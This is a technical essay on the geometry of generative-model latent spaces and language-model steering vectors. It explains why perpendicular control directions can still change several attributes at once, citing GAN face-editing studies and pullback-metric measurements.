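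The model with both correlated factors and entangled controls in the previous section has read-outs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first control (a, b) needs a = 1 and 0.6a + 0.8b = 0, which gives (1, −0.75), the film-maker's correction for grey hair. The second needs a = 0 and 0.8b = 1, which gives (0, 1.25). Both controls have length 1.25 and their inner product is −0.9375, so their cosine is −0.6. They are independent, although they are about 127 degrees apart.

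The table compares three pairs of controls for the example with unequal variances.

| Controls | Angle between them | Change in s₁ and s₂ along the first | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean differences, (4, 4) and (4, −4) | 90° | 20 and 12 | 0.6 |
| Read-outs, (4, 1) and (4, −1) | 28° | 17 and 15 | 0.88 |
| Dual basis, (1, 4) and (1, −4) | 152° | 8 and 0 | 0 |

Independent controls can also be perpendicular if the space has spare dimensions. Suppose a third coordinate affects neither score. Extending the controls to (1, −0.75, 0.97) and (0, 1.25, 0.97) makes them orthogonal, to within rounding, without changing their effects on either score. This orthogonality doesn't help the user, and the added movement along the third coordinate may change something that nobody scored.

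The dual basis is exact only if the read-outs are exact. In a linear model, regressing the scores on the codes recovers the read-outs, because it multiplies Cov(z, s) = Σr by Σ⁻¹. But language model activations have thousands of dimensions, and Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than that, so their covariance estimate had no inverse. They had to add a multiple of the identity matrix to it, which moves the result back towards the mean difference.

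The choice of which vectors to invert also matters. Ogasawara and colleagues put the steering vectors themselves into a matrix U, convert each activation to coordinates with U⁻¹, change the coordinate for one trait and convert back. This leaves the other traits' coordinates unchanged, but changing coordinate j by one still adds the original vector uⱼ to the activation. With U built from (4, 4) and (4, −4), raising the first coordinate by one leaves the second coordinate unchanged but raises the second attribute score by 12. The method does help a user work out how far to move along each vector when setting several traits together, and Ogasawara and colleagues report that interference fell, though not that it disappeared.

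### Rescaling the latent space

Replace every code z by z′ = Az, where A is an invertible matrix, and let the new generator undo this before it runs: g′(z′) = g(A⁻¹z′). The outputs are the same as before. A control v becomes Av and a read-out r becomes A⁻ᵀr (A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A), so their inner product is unchanged:

(A⁻ᵀr)·(Av) = rᵀA⁻¹Av = r·v.

The change of coordinates therefore preserves the cross-effects but generally not the angle between two controls. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve angles. They also criticise the habit of treating controls and read-outs as the same kind of object just because a computer stores both as lists of d numbers.

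Halving the second coordinate in the running example changes the mean-difference controls to (4, 2) and (4, −2). The read-outs (4, 1) and (4, −1) become the same two vectors, because their second entries double. The code now has variance one in both coordinates, so InterFaceGAN's assumption holds and each mean difference equals its read-out. The cosine between the controls is 12/20 = 0.6, which matches the spillover. The original right angle came from the units of the second coordinate. Rescaling a code so that its covariance becomes the identity is called whitening.

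Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model comes with one particular set of coordinates and that its angles are facts about that model, but say that anyone who draws a more general conclusion has to show that the angles recur across training runs. The freedom to change coordinates also depends on the layer. The attention mechanism compares two kinds of vectors, queries and keys, through their inner products, so an invertible change to one can cancel a matching change to the other. This makes angles among queries, or among keys, arbitrary. The same change has no effect on the activations between layers, where people usually add steering vectors, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there.

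### The causal inner product

The linear model is exact in the last step of a language model. The network turns a text into a vector h and stores a vector γ(y) for each word y. The probability of y as the next word is proportional to exp(h·γ(y)). The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore h·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), a linear score with read-out γ(queen) − γ(king). For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) by Aγ(y) and every h by A⁻ᵀh leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it does not favour one inner product over another.

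Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose an inner product that reflects the meaning of concepts. They call two concepts causally separable if a word can take any combination of their values. Language and gender are separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. The read-out for a concept W, written γ_W, is the common direction of differences such as γ(queen) − γ(king). Park et al. prove that if a control for W does not change any concept separable from W, it must have a positive inner product with γ_W and a zero inner product with γ_Z for every such concept Z. This is the dual-basis condition, up to the length of the control.

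A causal inner product has the form ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb, with M chosen so that the read-outs of separable concepts are orthogonal. Mγ_W is then a control for W, because its ordinary inner product with γ_Z is γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0. To find M without listing thousands of concepts, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. For example, learning that such a word is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption doesn't cover ordinary text, where French passages might well be about men more often. They also assume that there are enough separable concepts to span the space. These conditions still leave one free number for each dimension, and they acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing these numbers. Setting all of the numbers to one gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, so the control is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W.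 Rescaling the space changes Cov(γ) and γ_W together, so this control has the same effect in any coordinates.

In LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under this inner product. Adding the male-to-female control raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without changing those of "King" over "king". Most separable pairs in LLaMA-2 were also nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product, which surprised Park and colleagues, but that inner product failed to reflect meaning in the smaller Gemma-2B. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) offers some independent support, reporting that a method for extracting features from word vectors found no coherent ones unless the vectors were whitened first.

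Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the right angles are poor evidence about what a model has learned. They tested a follow-up paper on concept hierarchies that uses the same whitening. Joy was nearly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random, unrelated objects also produced near-right angles, as did word vectors from an untrained model. Whitening pushes word vectors apart, and near-right angles are common by chance in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions anyway. They also note that the framework covers only concepts that a single word can express, which leaves out sycophancy and truthfulness.

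This criticism undermines the right angles as evidence of learned structure, but it does not change how a control's effect is calculated. At the last layer, the control Mγ_W changes the log-odds for Z by γ_ZᵀMγ_W, whether that value is small because of training or because of the number of dimensions. The result for joy and sadness is more of a problem for steering, since someone who wants to increase joy may not want a control that leaves sadness unchanged.

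Log-odds between two chosen words also don't measure how steering affects the probabilities of other words. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B from verbs such as "maintain" to "maintains" by adding a read-out vector to h, and much of the probability went to the unrelated word "to". Their alternative, dual steering, adds the read-out vector to the average word vector under the model's current predictions, then finds the h that produces this new average. They prove that, for a given change in the read-out, this minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions. A small step of this kind moves h along C⁻¹γ_W, where C is the covariance of the word vectors weighted by their current probabilities. The formula matches the control from the causal inner product except for the weights, which depend on h, so the best direction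 changes as h changes.

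## How a nonlinear generator couples perpendicular inputs

In a linear model, the cross-effect matrix is the same for every latent code, but in a trained generator it changes from code to code, so an age control may add eyeglasses to one face and not to another. Some of this coupling appears in the generator's derivatives. The data can also make coupling unavoidable. When some combinations of factors are rare or missing, a generator with independent latents cannot both reproduce the data and keep a separate axis for each factor.

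### The pullback metric

For a small number ε, the step εv changes the output by about εJv, where J is the Jacobian at the current code. The output changes for two directions v and u have an inner product proportional to

(Jv)·(Ju) = vᵀJᵀJu.

The inner product vᵀJᵀJu is zero for every perpendicular pair v and u only if JᵀJ is a multiple of the identity matrix. If v and u are unit vectors along two coordinate axes, the product is an off-diagonal entry of JᵀJ, so all off-diagonal entries must be zero. If v = (1, 1) and u = (1, −1) in the plane of those axes, the product is the difference between the two corresponding diagonal entries, so these must be equal.

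The toy generator (z₁², z₁z₂) meets neither condition at the code (1, 2), where JᵀJ has rows (8, 2) and (2, 1). The perpendicular latent axes produce output changes of (2, 2) and (0, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. At (3, 0), the rows of JᵀJ are (36, 0) and (0, 9). The axes now produce perpendicular changes, but the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) produce (6, 3) and (6, −3), which are 53 degrees apart.

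Geometers call JᵀJ the pullback metric because it gives small latent steps the lengths and angles they have in the output space. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (Shao, Kumar and Fletcher, 2017) writes it as G(z) and uses uᵀG(z)v as the inner product of u and v at the code z. *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) derives the same matrix by showing that if two nearby codes differ by d, the squared distance between their outputs is about dᵀJᵀJd. The length of a latent step under this metric therefore depends on its starting point and direction.

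A symmetric matrix always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, so at any single code some perpendicular directions produce perpendicular output changes, but other pairs generally do not. If two unit eigenvectors have eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, their sum and difference are perpendicular, but the resulting output changes have a cosine of (λ₁ − λ₂)/(λ₁ + λ₂). For eigenvalues of 36 and 9, the cosine is 0.6. If one eigenvalue is 100 times the other, the cosine is 0.98, so the two perpendicular inputs have almost the same effect.

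Perpendicular output changes can affect the same attributes. In the entangled-only model, J is a rotation, so JᵀJ is the identity and J preserves every right angle, yet each axis changes both scores. When the outputs are pixels, changes to separate attributes need not be perpendicular, since a smile and a turn of the head can alter the same pixels. The metric shows that right angles in the latent space carry little information about the output. Finding a cross-effect requires differentiating the attribute score.

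### Measurements in trained generators

In trained GANs, the metric is far from a multiple of the identity. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) computed it at 100 to 1,000 random codes in each of seven GANs. They measured output changes with LPIPS, an image distance computed from a neural network's activations that approximates human judgements of similarity. The metric's eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude.

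The table gives some of Wang and Ponce's results. The third column gives the number of eigenvectors that together account for 99 per cent of the sum of the eigenvalues. For the last two columns, they took the eigenvectors at one code, measured how fast the image changed along each one at another code, and correlated these rates with the second code's eigenvalues.

| Latent space | Dimensions | Dimensions for 99% | Consistency between codes, log scale | Consistency, linear scale |
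|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, faces | 512 | 57 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| BigGAN, many object classes | 256 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| StyleGAN, faces, Z | 512 | 12 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| StyleGAN, faces, W | 512 | 124 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| StyleGAN2, faces at 512 pixels, Z | 512 | 7 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| StyleGAN2, faces at 512 pixels, W | 512 | 153 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

This concentration makes nearly perpendicular directions overlap in the output. Suppose that seven dimensions of a 512-dimensional space affected the output equally and the rest had no effect. Two random directions would have a typical cosine of 0.04, but their output changes would have a typical cosine of about 1/√7, or 0.38. Unequal eigenvalues among the seven dimensions would raise the output cosine further.

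Differences between the eigenvalues are easy to miss because a random direction mixes all the eigenvectors, so the rate at which it changes the image is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. In 512 dimensions, the standard deviation of this rate across random directions is about 16 times smaller than that of the eigenvalues. Every random direction therefore seems to change the image at a similar rate, which Wang and Ponce call an "illusion of isotropy."

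Wang and Ponce also showed edited images to 185 people. Only 48.5 per cent saw any change along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, compared with 93.5 per cent along those with the largest, even though the steps along the largest were 5 to 10 times shorter. Adding a small-eigenvalue direction to a control hardly changes the edit but changes the control's angle. Suppose u ages a face and n, which is perpendicular to u and equally long, changes nothing visible. Then u + n and u − n are perpendicular, but both age the face by the same amount. When Wang and Ponce removed large components from directions that earlier methods had found, the edits kept their meaning.

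Training appears to create much of this inequality. In a trained BigGAN, later layers amplify the same directions as early layers. When Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights within each layer, the layers no longer amplified the same directions, and the eigenvalues were more equal.

Low curvature in a generated surface does not ensure that perpendicular latent directions produce perpendicular output changes. Shao and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder with 32 latent numbers on celebrity faces and another on photographs of house numbers. They found that straight lines in the latent space were close to geodesics, the shortest paths under the pullback metric, and concluded that the generated surfaces have very little curvature. But the linear model with both correlated factors and entangled controls has no curvature at all, and its straight lines are exact geodesics, yet its axes produce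 output changes with an inner product of 0.48. Shao and colleagues also warn against equating flatness with linearity, since a rolled-up sheet of paper is flat in this sense.

The metric made a larger difference in Arvanitidis and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits. They clustered the codes of three digits, using either ordinary latent distance or distance under the metric. Using the metric raised the accuracy score from 78 to 94 per cent for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 65 to 81 per cent for 5, 6 and 9. But their metric has a second term that makes distances large where the generator is uncertain, and they had to design a new variance network to make this term work properly away from the data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the uncertainty rather than from the distortion of angles.

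The metric also depends on how one measures distance between outputs. If a matrix M defines that distance, the metric becomes JᵀMJ. For three image GANs, Wang and Ponce found that a pixel distance, a structural similarity index and LPIPS gave nearly the same matrix, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between entries. For a GAN that generates piano recordings, comparing waveforms and comparing spectrograms gave matrices with a correlation of only 0.53. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) adds that a metric based on an ordinary classifier's features inherits the classifier's weakness to adversarial changes, tiny alterations that fool it.

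Researchers now apply the same construction to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Many of these models work on a compressed code that a decoder turns into pixels. According to *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025), the usual assumption that this code has Euclidean geometry is generally wrong. *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (2026) uses the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as controls on the model's conditioning input, which guides what the model generates. These controls are perpendicular and change the output a lot, which suits the paper's aim of variety, but the construction does not ensure that each one changes only a single attribute.

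For language models, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) makes a similar objection to the ordinary inner product, which weights all 4,096 directions of an activation vector equally even though most of them hardly affect behaviour. *FishBack* (2026) computes the metric through all the layers above the steering point. Each layer stretches some directions more than others, and these differences can build up. The resulting matrix has no inverse, and *FishBack* adds a correction before using it to choose a steering direction.

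### Why a clean direction leaks further on

The Jacobian describes very small steps. Over a longer step, the change in a score sᵢ also depends on its Hessian Hᵢ, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the code:

sᵢ(z + αv) ≈ sᵢ(z) + α(∇sᵢ·v) + ½α² vᵀHᵢv.

Here ∇sᵢ is the vector of first derivatives. If ∇sᵢ·v = 0, the direction v is clean at z, but the last term can still change the score. This leak grows with the square of the distance, so an edit twice as long leaks four times as much. (Wang and Ponce call their metric a Hessian too, but they differentiate a squared distance, and the result contains only first derivatives of the generator.)

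Using two controls together adds a term, αβ vᵀHᵢu, that neither produces alone. In the toy generator, the second output is z₁z₂. Starting from (0, 0), raising either latent alone by 1 leaves this output at 0, while raising both makes it 1, so testing the controls one at a time would show no effect on it. Some training methods penalise such terms.

A small example shows how a leak can coexist with uncorrelated scores. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let

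s₁ = z₁ and s₂ = z₂ + z₁²/2.

The covariance of the scores is half the average of z₁³, which is zero by symmetry. The cross-effect matrix has rows (1, 0) and (z₁, 1), so the effect of the first control on the second score depends on the starting point. Moving z₁ from 0 to 2 raises s₂ by 2, moving it from 1 to 3 raises s₂ by 4, and moving it from −1 to 1 leaves s₂ unchanged.

By Stein's identity, which Bai and Duan used in their argument for uncorrelated latents, this covariance equals the average derivative of s₂ with respect to z₁. That derivative is z₁, which averages to zero because its positive and negative values cancel. But its root-mean-square size is 1, as large as the intended effect on s₁. A test that averages signed changes over many codes would therefore miss this entanglement, as would a test of small steps at z₁ = 0. This generator also has zero curvature, since it maps a plane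 onto a plane.

No fixed direction keeps s₂ constant while s₁ changes. Moving along (a, b) changes s₂ at the rate az₁ + b, which is zero only where z₁ = −b/a. The direction that changes only s₁ is (1, −z₁), which turns as z₁ changes during the edit. It is perpendicular to (0, 1), the direction that changes only s₂, only where z₁ = 0. *SC2GAN* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives nonlinear relationships of this sort as a reason why projecting one face-editing direction off another can fail. In this example, regressing the scores on the code gives the read-outs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are already perpendicular, so projection leaves them unchanged.

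A user can still make a clean edit by following a curve. Starting from (0, 0), a straight edit that raises z₁ by 2 also raises s₂ by 2. Four steps that each raise z₁ by 0.5 along the current clean direction raise s₂ by only 0.5 in total, and twenty steps of 0.1 raise it by only 0.1. *FishBack* makes large changes to a language model in a similar way, recalculating its metric and target after each step.

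How much the clean directions turn in real generators is less certain. The log-scale consistency in the table is fairly high, so directions with a strong effect at one code usually have a strong effect at another, but their cross-effects may still change. Wang and Ponce avoided comparing the angles of eigenvectors because eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues can easily swap or mix. On the linear scale, where the strongest directions count most, the consistency for StyleGAN's Z space is only 0.38.

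*Geometric Decoupling* (Liang, Chen and Lai, 2026) measured how quickly the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue rotates in latent diffusion models, dividing its change between nearby codes by the distance between them. This rate rose sharply when a prompt led the model to generate an image unlike its training data, such as one with a malformed structure. An editing direction is therefore likely to remain accurate over a shorter distance for unusual images. However, the eigenvector can also rotate quickly just because the two largest eigenvalues are close, which is the problem Wang and Ponce wanted to avoid.

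### Missing combinations force entanglement

Correlated data can rule out separate axes before any question of curvature or training arises. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and each score depends on one latent only, so s₁ = f₁(z₁) and s₂ = f₂(z₂). For any sets of values A and B,

P(s₁ ∈ A and s₂ ∈ B) = P(f₁(z₁) ∈ A) · P(f₂(z₂) ∈ B) = P(s₁ ∈ A) · P(s₂ ∈ B).

The scores are therefore independent. If s₁ can take values near a and s₂ can take values near b, both probabilities are positive, and so is their product, which is the probability of getting a combination near (a, b). The support of the scores, meaning the set of combinations that can occur, is thus a product set. For two continuous ranges, this is a full rectangle.

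If the scores in the data are dependent, or if a corner of the rectangle is empty, a generator that reproduces the data from independent latents must have at least one latent axis along which both scores change. Rotating the axes of a standard Gaussian latent space does not remove this coupling, because the coordinates along any set of perpendicular axes are also independent.

Träuble and colleagues prove a similar result, assuming that the map between the true factors and the latents is smooth and has a smooth inverse. They explain that a disentangled model with an independent prior would generate every combination of factors, including those outside the training distribution, and would therefore have a lower likelihood. A generator can thus keep its axes separate if it produces some combinations more often than they occur in the data, but training discourages this.

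Consider two scores spread evenly over the unit square with its top-right quarter missing, so that s₁ and s₂ are never both above 0.5. Their correlation is −0.36. One way to generate them from latents spread evenly between 0 and 1 is the conditional-quantile map. It sets s₁ to the value that a fraction z₁ of all samples fall below, and then sets s₂ to the value that a fraction z₂ of the samples with this s₁ fall below. Two-thirds of the samples have s₁ below 0.5, which gives

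- s₁ = 0.75z₁ and s₂ = z₂ when z₁ is at most 2/3;
- s₁ = 1.5z₁ − 0.5 and s₂ = z₂/2 when z₁ is larger.

At z₂ = 0.8, moving z₁ from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the scores (s₁, s₂) from (0.375, 0.8) to (0.7, 0.4). This raises s₁ as intended but also halves s₂, because (0.7, 0.8) lies in the missing quarter. Moving z₂ changes only s₂. If the map set s₂ first, moving z₂ could change both scores.

The Jacobian of this map is diagonal everywhere except at z₁ = 2/3, where s₂ jumps, so small test steps would almost never detect the entanglement. The output of a continuous network cannot jump, but it can change very steeply within a narrow band of codes. *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) raises a more extreme case, in which a diffusion model has to turn one Gaussian cloud of codes into separate clusters of images. The map's steepness may then grow without limit.

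Spare latents can partly avoid this coupling. Let s₁ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₃ and s₂ = 0.8z₂ + 0.6z₃, with all three latents independent. The scores have a correlation of 0.36, but z₁ changes only s₁ and z₂ changes only s₂. Only z₃ changes both, and an editor can hold it fixed. Correlation between factors therefore does not entangle every pair of perpendicular controls.

Missing combinations still limit what such controls can do. With z₃ fixed, two clean controls can reach a full rectangle of score combinations, and in an exact generator this rectangle must fit inside the support. In the square with the missing quarter, the rectangle cannot extend above 0.5 in both scores, so if one control can raise s₁ to 1, s₂ must stay at or below 0.5.

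### StyleGAN's intermediate space

The same problem motivated StyleGAN's second latent space. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) gives the example of a training set that varies in masculinity and hair length but contains no long-haired men. Codes in Z follow a fixed distribution, and the generator must turn them into images in which each combination is as frequent as in the data. The map from Z to the two factors therefore has to curve so that no code produces a long-haired man.

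Since W doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, the eight-layer network that maps Z to W can handle the nonlinearity, leaving the scores linear in W. In the quadratic example, W could use the coordinates w₁ = z₁ and w₂ = z₂ + z₁²/2. These equal the two scores, so changing one coordinate while holding the other fixed changes only one score, whatever the starting point. The coordinates are no longer independent, because the average w₂ for a given w₁ is w₁²/2, but they don't need to be.

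This argument does not guarantee that training will find such a W. Karras and colleagues suggest that it should, because realistic images should be easier to generate from separate factors. They report better scores for W than for Z on two measures they devised, and the metric's eigenvalues also fit this suggestion. For StyleGAN's faces, 124 dimensions of W account for 99 per cent of the eigenvalue sum, compared with 12 of Z. But more equal eigenvalues do not guarantee separate controls, as the entangled-only model shows.

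W also does not fill in the missing combinations. For the square with an empty quarter, the codes in a perfect W would match the scores and so fill the same L-shaped region. Raising w₁ from 0.375 to 0.7 at w₂ = 0.8 would now keep the second coordinate fixed, but it would produce a code the generator never received in training. The generator might then output the new combination or a distorted image. Karras and colleagues acknowledge that W may contain such regions, even on a straight line between two ordinary codes, and that the generator handles them badly.

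Chen and colleagues found that old people without eyeglasses and men with lipstick occupy sparse regions of W, StyleGAN2's intermediate latent space. A direction learned from ordinary samples of W can therefore pick up the correlation between age and eyeglasses, even if W has a clean direction for each. Their method creates images with the rare combinations, finds their codes in W, and relearns the directions from the more balanced set.

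Studies of disentanglement often use artificial datasets made for this research. Karras and colleagues point out that these datasets contain every combination of factors with equal frequency, which hides the problem.

### Factorised support

When independence is too strict a requirement for a code, one can require only that every combination of coordinate values be possible. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, call the support factorised when it equals the product of the supports of the individual coordinates. Independence implies factorised support, but correlated coordinates can have it too. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so animal and background are correlated, yet a cow on sand is possible. Roth and colleagues note that Wang and Jordan separately reached the same principle in 2021,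 from a causal definition of disentanglement.

The training penalty for this condition is the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any combination in the product set to the nearest combination that occurs. For the square with its missing quarter, the worst combination is (1, 1), which is 0.5 away from its nearest neighbours in the support, (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5). For two Gaussian latents with a correlation of 0.6, the distance is zero because every combination has positive density. The correlated-only model therefore meets the condition, although its latents are dependent.

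Roth and colleagues estimate the distance from batches of codes and sum it over pairs of coordinates, because no dataset of realistic size contains every combination of many factors. They trained models on data with artificial correlations and tested them on uncorrelated data, scoring from 0 to 100 how close each coordinate came to encoding a single factor. On synthetic pictures of an object in a room, the penalty raised the median score of a β-VAE from 71 to 91 when the training data had no correlations, and from 38 to 64 when one factor was correlated with all the others. On a dataset of simple two-dimensional shapes with the latter kind of correlation, the score rose only from 11 to 16.

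If all combinations of the factors are possible, a code that separates them must meet this condition, but a code that mixes them can meet it too. The condition detects some mixing. For example, rotating an evenly filled square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, which is not a product set. But a rotated Gaussian still has positive density everywhere, so it would pass, and other transformations can mix the coordinates of a square and still fill it. Roth and colleagues therefore still rely on the tendencies of the encoder and decoder to find the right factors. If a combination is truly impossible, the factors themselves fail the condition, so the penalty pushes the code away from them.

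## Image models: perpendicular directions that still change two attributes

Shen and colleagues tested their face-editing method on two generators. The angle between two control directions roughly predicted how much editing one attribute would change the other in Progressive GAN, but not in StyleGAN's W space, where the "older" direction adds eyeglasses.

### Progressive GAN

Progressive GAN, trained on celebrity portraits, turns a Gaussian code directly into an image. Shen and colleagues studied five attributes: pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each pair, they compared the cosine between the two normals with the correlation between the two scores across the 500,000 generated faces. In the linear model, these numbers should be equal.

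In the journal version, Shen and colleagues measured the effect directly by moving 2,000 faces along each normal and scoring them again. A step along the age normal raised the gender score (towards male) by 0.35, and a step along the gender normal raised it by 0.59. In the linear model, the ratio of the first change to the second should also equal the cosine if the steps are equally long. The table gives this ratio for each direction of each pair.

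| Pair | Cosine of the normals | Correlation of the scores | Ratio when moving the first attribute | Ratio when moving the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

The other seven pairs all involve pose or smile. Their cosines lie between −0.10 and 0.04, and their correlations between −0.08 and 0.02.

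The linear model fits these results fairly well. The correlations are slightly smaller than the cosines, as expected if each score also varies in ways that a linear function of the code does not capture. The average of the two ratios is within 0.04 of the cosine for all three pairs. The individual ratios fit less well. For gender and eyeglasses they are 0.33 and 0.63, while the linear model predicts that they should be equal.

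The correlations come from the training photographs, where Shen and colleagues found nearly the same values as in the generated faces. Smiling and gender are correlated in FFHQ, StyleGAN's training set, but not in the celebrity portraits used to train Progressive GAN. A step towards "male" lowered the smile score by 0.24 in StyleGAN's Z space, but by only 0.07 in Progressive GAN.

In Progressive GAN, ageing a face also made it look more male. Shen and colleagues largely stopped this by projection, subtracting the gender component from the age direction. They also added eyeglasses while keeping age and gender roughly fixed.

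### StyleGAN's age direction

In W, nearly all the normals are orthogonal, even though the attributes are correlated in the photographs. Projection therefore subtracts almost nothing and barely changes the edited faces. The measured effects are smaller than in Z but far from zero.

| Latent space | Age control: change in age | Age control: change in eyeglasses | Eyeglasses control: change in eyeglasses | Eyeglasses control: change in age |
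|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| StyleGAN, Z | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| StyleGAN, W | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

In W, the age control raises the eyeglasses score about half as much as the eyeglasses control does. The linear model predicts almost no change in that score, because the two normals are perpendicular.

Shen and colleagues call this "over-disentanglement". They suggest that W stores a combination such as "man with eyeglasses" as a style of its own, so that the age direction already includes eyeglasses. This does not explain why the age and eyeglasses directions are perpendicular. If the eyeglasses score is linear in the code, moving along a direction raises the score only if that direction has a positive inner product with the score's read-out. So either the fitted eyeglasses normal is not the true read-out, or the score is not linear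 along the path.

A wrong normal is plausible because codes in W are not isotropic. A support vector machine with a very wide margin has a normal parallel to the difference of means, and perpendicular mean differences in the earlier linear example had a spillover of 0.6. If both W controls behaved like mean differences, their spillovers would be regression slopes of 0.20/0.54 = 0.37 and 0.09/0.41 = 0.22, and the product of these slopes would be the squared correlation of the scores. The implied correlation of about 0.29 is believable given the 0.35 in Progressive GAN's faces, so the StyleGAN result doesn't require curvature.

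Curvature could still contribute. A wrong normal causes unwanted changes that grow in proportion to the length of the edit, whereas curvature alone causes changes that grow with the square of the length. In Shen and colleagues' pictures, short edits look similar in Z and W, but longer edits in Z bring more unwanted changes. For example, one person loses their eyeglasses during a long gender edit. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their linear assumption may fail over long distances. But the pictures are not enough to tell the two causes apart for age and eyeglasses in W.

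Learning a new straight direction is a better test, and two groups have tried it. If curvature were the only cause, as in the earlier example with s₂ = z₂ + z₁²/2, no fixed direction could keep the second score constant. If the classifier had instead found the wrong direction, better training data should help.

### Rebalancing the faces

Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, trace the problem to the samples used to fit the directions. In Progressive GAN, most generated faces with eyeglasses are old men, and most without them are young women. A classifier that separates the two groups will therefore also pick up age and gender.

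Doubinsky and colleagues' remedy is to sample evenly. Four yes/no attributes (eyeglasses, gender, smile and age) have 16 combinations, and the researchers drew about equally from each until they had 1,000 codes. They then used the difference of means as the control. The table shows what happened when they added eyeglasses. They refitted InterFaceGAN's directions for the comparison.

| Latent space and method | Change in eyeglasses | Change towards male | Change towards older |
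|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, InterFaceGAN | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Progressive GAN, with projection | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Progressive GAN, balanced samples | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| StyleGAN Z, InterFaceGAN | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| StyleGAN Z, with projection | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| StyleGAN Z, balanced samples | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| StyleGAN W, InterFaceGAN | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| StyleGAN W, balanced samples | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

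Projection removed over half of the side effect on age in both Gaussian spaces, but it also weakened the intended edit. Balancing removed more of the side effect and weakened the edit less.

In W, balancing the samples did little to separate age from eyeglasses and gender. Making a face younger by 0.20 lowered the eyeglasses score by 0.11 with InterFaceGAN and by 0.09 with balanced samples, while the effect on gender grew from 0.11 to 0.15. Either W has no straight direction that controls age much better, or the samples were not good enough to find one.

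Chen and colleagues, who developed SC²GAN, favour the second explanation. They studied StyleGAN2, a later version of the network, and found similar correlations between attributes in the FFHQ photographs and in 500,000 generated images. They measured these with the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates from yes/no labels how strongly two underlying continuous traits are related. Balanced sampling can only reuse the few rare faces that the generator produces. These often lie close to the boundary, so they barely shift it, and the generator's images are worse in that region. When Chen and colleagues tried balanced sampling in W, the resulting direction made faces unnaturally dark.

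They therefore made the rare combinations themselves:

1. Learn an ordinary, entangled direction in W.
2. Copy each code 18 times, once for each layer input of the generator, and move only some of the copies. This can age a face without adding eyeglasses, but the change is often weak.
3. Search W for a single code that reproduces the edited image.
4. Add these codes to the original samples and learn the direction again.

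Chen and colleagues moved codes in nine steps along each direction and plotted the average change in the other attributes against the change in the target, measuring each change in standard deviations of that attribute's score. For the same change in the target, the relearned directions changed the other attributes less than the original ones did. This was true for all the attributes they tested and for two ways of learning directions, one of them InterFaceGAN's. Adding more of the new samples also made eyeglasses less likely to appear during ageing.

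These results suggest that a poorly estimated direction causes at least part of the problem in W, because another straight direction changes the unintended attribute less. They do not rule out curvature as a cause of the rest. The comparison with Shen and colleagues is also indirect, because projection failed for different reasons in the two models. Chen and colleagues describe the age and eyeglasses boundaries in StyleGAN2 as overlapping, so projection also removes much of the ageing. In the original StyleGAN, there was no overlap for projection to remove.

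### Is a right angle necessary?

Doubinsky and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that their balanced directions were nearly orthogonal, although the method did not require this. They suggest that orthogonality "could be a necessary condition for independent controls" and that this may explain why earlier methods based on orthogonal directions worked.

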